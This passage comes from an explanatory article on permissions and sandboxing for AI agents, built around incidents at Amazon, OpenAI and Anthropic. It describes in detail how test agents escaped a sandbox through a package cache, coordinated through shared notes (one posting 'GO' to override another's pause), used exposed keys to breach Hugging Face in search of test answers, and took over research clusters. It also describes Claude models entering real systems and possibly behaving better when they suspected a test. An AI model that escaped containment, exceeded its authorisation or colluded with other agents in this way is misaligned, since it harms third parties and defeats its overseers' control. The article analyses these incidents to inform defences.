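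The newspaper also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that the outage affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree about blame, but their accounts of the permissions are compatible. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment. In terms of R = p × D, Amazon's explanation is about D, because the role allowed too much damage whoever used it. The newspaper's sources were also worried about p, because engineers had let an agent resolve the problem on its own. Nothing published about the outage shows whether an agent is more likely than an engineer to choose deletion, and Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools.

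Amazon's explanation is a good argument for least privilege, but it also shows a weakness of the approach. If the role was misconfigured, someone had intended a narrower one, but a narrow role protects a system only if someone sets it up correctly. An agent that inherits an engineer's rights also inherits any mistakes in them.

After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company's retail website then had four serious incidents in one week, and traces one problem to inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an old internal wiki. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause (Fortune, 2026). An internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of incidents, but the reference was removed before a meeting about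 them.

### What six cyber agencies ask

In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They tell organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest that organisations check whether they could drop a repetitive task before giving it to an agent.

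On permissions, the agencies ask organisations to:

- give each agent its own identity, with only the rights its task needs
- replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done
- adjust rights for each sub-task, and withdraw extra rights as soon as it ends
- check authorisation at every request, not only when the agent starts
- prevent agents from changing their own privileges or writing to their own logs

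In one example, an agent that installs security patches can write anywhere on the company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't entitled to delete logs. If the agent could write only to the folders it patches, the log cleanup would fail, however innocent the request sounded.

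Besides limiting an agent's reach, the agencies ask for adversarial testing, monitoring, filters against prompt injection and overlapping layers of defence. Where these measures conflict with efficiency, the agencies prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment.

The agencies explain how to supervise high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to allow them, even though their advice on low-risk tasks, taken literally, rules out most of what Azure SRE Agent is for. They also recommend starting with little access and expanding it as evidence accumulates. An operations team could follow that advice by letting the agent diagnose problems for a few months before allowing it to restart anything. The guidance doesn't estimate the drawbacks of these controls, but Santos-Grueiro's results suggest that withdrawing rights after every sub-task could leave a good deal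 of work unfinished.

### When human approval earns its cost

Asking a person is worthwhile when

p × D × q > c,

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, D is the damage it would do, q is the share of wrong actions the reviewer would stop, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose a review takes $5 of someone's time. If restarting a test machine has a 1% chance of causing $100 of damage, even a perfect reviewer saves only $1 on average. If deleting a database has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 million of damage, a reviewer who stops just 13.6% of wrong actions, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, still saves $136.

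Waiting for approval also costs money. If an outage costs $500 a minute and the engineer on call takes ten minutes to answer, the company loses $5,000 before anyone reads the agent's request to restart a server. Staging the agent's changes for later review, as GitHub does, isn't an option for live repairs.

Both Microsoft and the six agencies keep human approval for actions that are hard to reverse or could do great harm. The agencies' examples include resetting a system, deleting critical records and sending traffic out of the network. Requiring approval for outgoing traffic is harder to justify as a general rule, because Azure SRE Agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident, and a person who had to approve every outgoing connection would soon suffer from approval fatigue. An allow-list can handle the routine connections and leave only the unusual ones for a person to approve.

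The agencies also insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary. Antigravity's recommended settings left that decision to the agent, so they would not meet this requirement. Microsoft's planned guard is a less clear case because it is separate from the agent and will follow rules its designers set, but will itself determine which actions need human approval.

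The value of q depends heavily on what the reviewer sees. An engineer asked to approve shutting down a virtual machine, with no further detail, will probably agree. If the request also shows that two of the five safety checks never ran, the engineer has a reason to refuse. Microsoft therefore wants people to approve an operation together with its target and evidence, rather than a command alone.

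It also helps if the reviewer isn't the person who started the agent and wants the job finished. Amazon's peer review has a colleague review production access before anyone gets it, which should mean far fewer requests than approving each command. But the colleague has to judge the access before anyone knows what the agent will do with it, so the role still needs to exclude deletions the job doesn't require.

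## The OpenAI evaluation that reached Hugging Face: a boundary that failed

Most of the designs described so far rely on a sandbox to keep the agent's code away from credentials and outside networks. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a sandbox during a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* points out that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

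### The test conditions

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent has to exploit a program to retrieve a hidden answer.

OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran the test without its customer safeguards. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models were less likely to refuse to hack something and that no classifiers blocked dangerous activity. The test also left out the instructions, harness and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products, and nothing monitored the models' written reasoning. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

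The tasks also rewarded persistence. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and some of these may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

The incident therefore shows what capable models can do when a company asks them to hack, removes the usual safeguards and gives them problems they can't solve. It is poor evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would try something similar.

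### One permitted route

Each agent had a computer with a shell and could install software packages. OpenAI controlled the network separately. In this test the agents had no direct internet access, and the only permitted route out was Artifactory, a package cache made by JFrog and hosted by OpenAI. When an agent needed a package, the cache could download it for the agent.

This was much stricter than an open network, but the cache had internet access, so an agent that could misuse the cache could get online. By late May, agents in training runs had done this. OpenAI rebuilt the cache in early July and resumed its security tests on July 7. A day later, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw, which neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about.

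OpenAI had given many of its sandboxes the same credential for the cache, and from May agents also used it to leave notes for agents working on other tasks. OpenAI's technical report says they needed no software flaw to do this. An agent has to read from a cache to install a package, but it doesn't have to leave anything there for others to find. Letting agents leave notes was therefore a failure of least privilege, even before any boundary was breached.

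Sharing discoveries made each one far more serious. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.2% chance of finding a way out. If they can't communicate, two will get out on average. If the first to succeed can post instructions for the others, all 1,000 might get out.

The notes also weakened the agents' restraint. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

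In a passage quoted by Willison, the cryptographer Matthew Green argues that the same thing could happen outside a laboratory, with email, Slack and shared documents carrying hostile instructions from one personal agent to the next, as the cache did between sandboxes.

### What lay beyond the cache

Once online, the agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to ExploitGym. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing which model was responsible. The company later reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

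Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. By July 19 they had administrator access to a cluster (a group of machines managed together) and could reach secrets stored in the cloud. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

Three of the failures gave the agents much more than the failed component needed for its job:

| What failed | What the agents could then reach | What would have reduced the damage |
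|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package cache | The internet | A cache stocked in advance, with no internet access of its own |
| Hugging Face's dataset servers | Credentials for production systems, then private code and other machines | Servers that hold no credentials beyond those needed to process a dataset |
| A machine in OpenAI's research cluster | The rest of the cluster and some cloud secrets | Machines that can't manage their neighbours or request unrelated secrets |

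The cache is the clearest example. If OpenAI had stocked it in advance and disconnected it, an agent that exploited the same flaw would have gained control of just a collection of software packages. The drawback is that agents could have installed only the packages someone had thought to include.

One inner control did work for a time. On July 9, an agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to contact the internet directly, but OpenAI's separate network controls blocked the attempt. The agent got online only by going through the cache, the one exception those controls allowed.

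### Credentials on both sides

OpenAI hadn't given the agents any keys to Hugging Face. The agents found 14 that other people had exposed on the public internet, which let them upload material to the site. Keeping your own secrets out of an agent's environment doesn't stop the agent from using somebody else's. A working limit on network access would have prevented this, and so would cancelling the exposed keys before the agents found them.

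To get into Hugging Face's internal systems, the agents needed both the users' keys and flaws in the servers that process uploaded datasets. Those servers could read credentials for production systems. GitHub had identified much the same problem in its ordinary workflows, where strangers' content and valuable secrets share one trust domain.

The agents eventually collected credentials for databases, messaging, code and cloud services. A server that processes datasets has no obvious need for most of these, although the agents may have found some only after taking over the machines around it.

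OpenAI's shared credential caused problems beyond the message board. In June, agents used it with a flaw in the cache to gain administrator access to the cache. Separate credentials for each run might not have prevented this, but they would have made it easier to identify the responsible run and revoke its access.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs when it rebuilt the cache. Agents later obtained the key that the cache used to sign its login tokens and left a copy where other agents could read it. On July 19, agents running a different model found the copy and made themselves administrators again. Cancelling individual accounts doesn't keep an intruder out if the intruder can create new ones.

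### A weak wall, or too much behind it

The incident can be read as showing that a sandbox is only a hardened barrier whose flaws capable models will find. OpenAI had tested this sandbox and thought it sound. The cache was a commercial product, so the failure doesn't fit Anthropic's view that custom components are the weak ones. When OpenAI closed one route, agents soon found another.

*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) offers similar evidence from a tester who found that GPT-5.6-Cyber could defeat an off-the-shelf virtual machine and concluded that such machines have "too much attack surface". Even connecting a display adds code that an agent can attack. Zechner's whack-a-mole objection to permission prompts therefore applies to sandboxes too.

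Some of the failures were more ordinary. The agents that took over the research cluster used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the cache's machine without fixing that flaw, which had been public for weeks. OpenAI also had warnings. One of its teams saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

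The other reading is that the damage grew because the package cache could reach too much once the boundary failed. A flaw in the cache had to be exploited before anything else could happen, but the flaw didn't determine the extent of that access. OpenAI's engineers similarly call least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "as vital as ever", and add that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

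Both readings are partly right. The first explains how the agents got out, and the second explains why their escape had such large consequences. The second is more useful to a designer, who can decide what a flaw will expose even without knowing which flaw an agent will find next.

Least privilege inside the outer boundary has the same weakness as the boundary itself, though. Other software has to enforce each inner limit, and the agents attacked that software too. Inner limits do reliably make more work for an intruder, which gives defenders time. The agents needed about three days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it improved that monitoring with hindsight.

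### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI required every sandbox in the affected research environment to run in a small virtual machine, and initially blocked all outgoing traffic. It later removed the package cache from that environment. In the longer term, OpenAI plans to use two separate network controls, one around each sandbox and another around the cluster, and to prevent the agents' machines from changing either. It assumes that agents may take over a whole cluster, and aims to leave them few or no ways out if they do.

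These changes slowed OpenAI's research. The company paused some training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company was concerned about both the incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

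The new boundary soon had a gap too. On September 20, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. In its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

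A stored copy of the web limits what an agent can reach, much as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does, but something still has to confine the agent's traffic to that copy. A safety case has a similar weakness because it depends on assumptions about the boundary. Even so, OpenAI argued a week later in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

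OpenAI then used its strongest models to attack its own boundaries. The results included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks, according to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published in October. Finding such flaws this way is better than finding them during a training run, but their variety also supports the pessimistic view of sandboxes.

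In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described different protections for three stages of a model's life. OpenAI emphasizes containment during research. It relies on alignment tests and close monitoring when its own staff use a model, and on protections against misuse and misalignment at scale when customers do. This division makes sense because a model in development may not have finished its safety training, and a product often needs access that a research model doesn't.

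OpenAI now runs training offline, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The automatic stop is probably more important, because in June the people who saw the alert decided to let the test continue.

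### Anthropic's tests with an open network

If somebody forgets to set up a boundary, an agent can reach real systems without having to break through one. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic found a fourth case in August.

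Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the same outside partner built all four tests. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the open internet. As in OpenAI's test, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its products.

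This mistake should be easy to detect, since a short program can try to contact the internet from inside the sandbox before each test and cancel the test if it connects. This check wouldn't have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's cache.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some tests that had also been online. The fourth incident happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious as those four.

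In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a failure of operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The same post mentions a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so no boundary had failed.

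### How much the model's behavior matters

If g is the chance that a boundary has a gap an agent can find, and u is the chance that the agent uses the gap, the chance of an escape is

g × u.

A better sandbox lowers g, and better training lowers u. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, the gap was always there, so g was 1 and the only protection was the model's behavior. Training therefore matters most when the boundary has already failed.

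Anthropic has measured something close to u by deliberately weakening a sandbox and counting how often a model used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If a sandbox had a gap in one run out of 100, the newer model would escape in about 3 runs out of 10,000 and the older one in 39.

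This large improvement came without taking anything away from the agent. OpenAI's experiments after the July incident support the same conclusion. When OpenAI repeated the security test with the harness and instructions from its coding product, Codex, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. Codex's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs that OpenAI checked. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and it designed the experiments after learning what had gone wrong.

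Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could come from this suspicion, since a model might behave worse when it doesn't think it is being watched.

A model that wrongly believes it is in a test could also be more dangerous in real use, because it may think the systems it attacks are part of the exercise. Anthropic's models had been told this when they entered real companies' systems.
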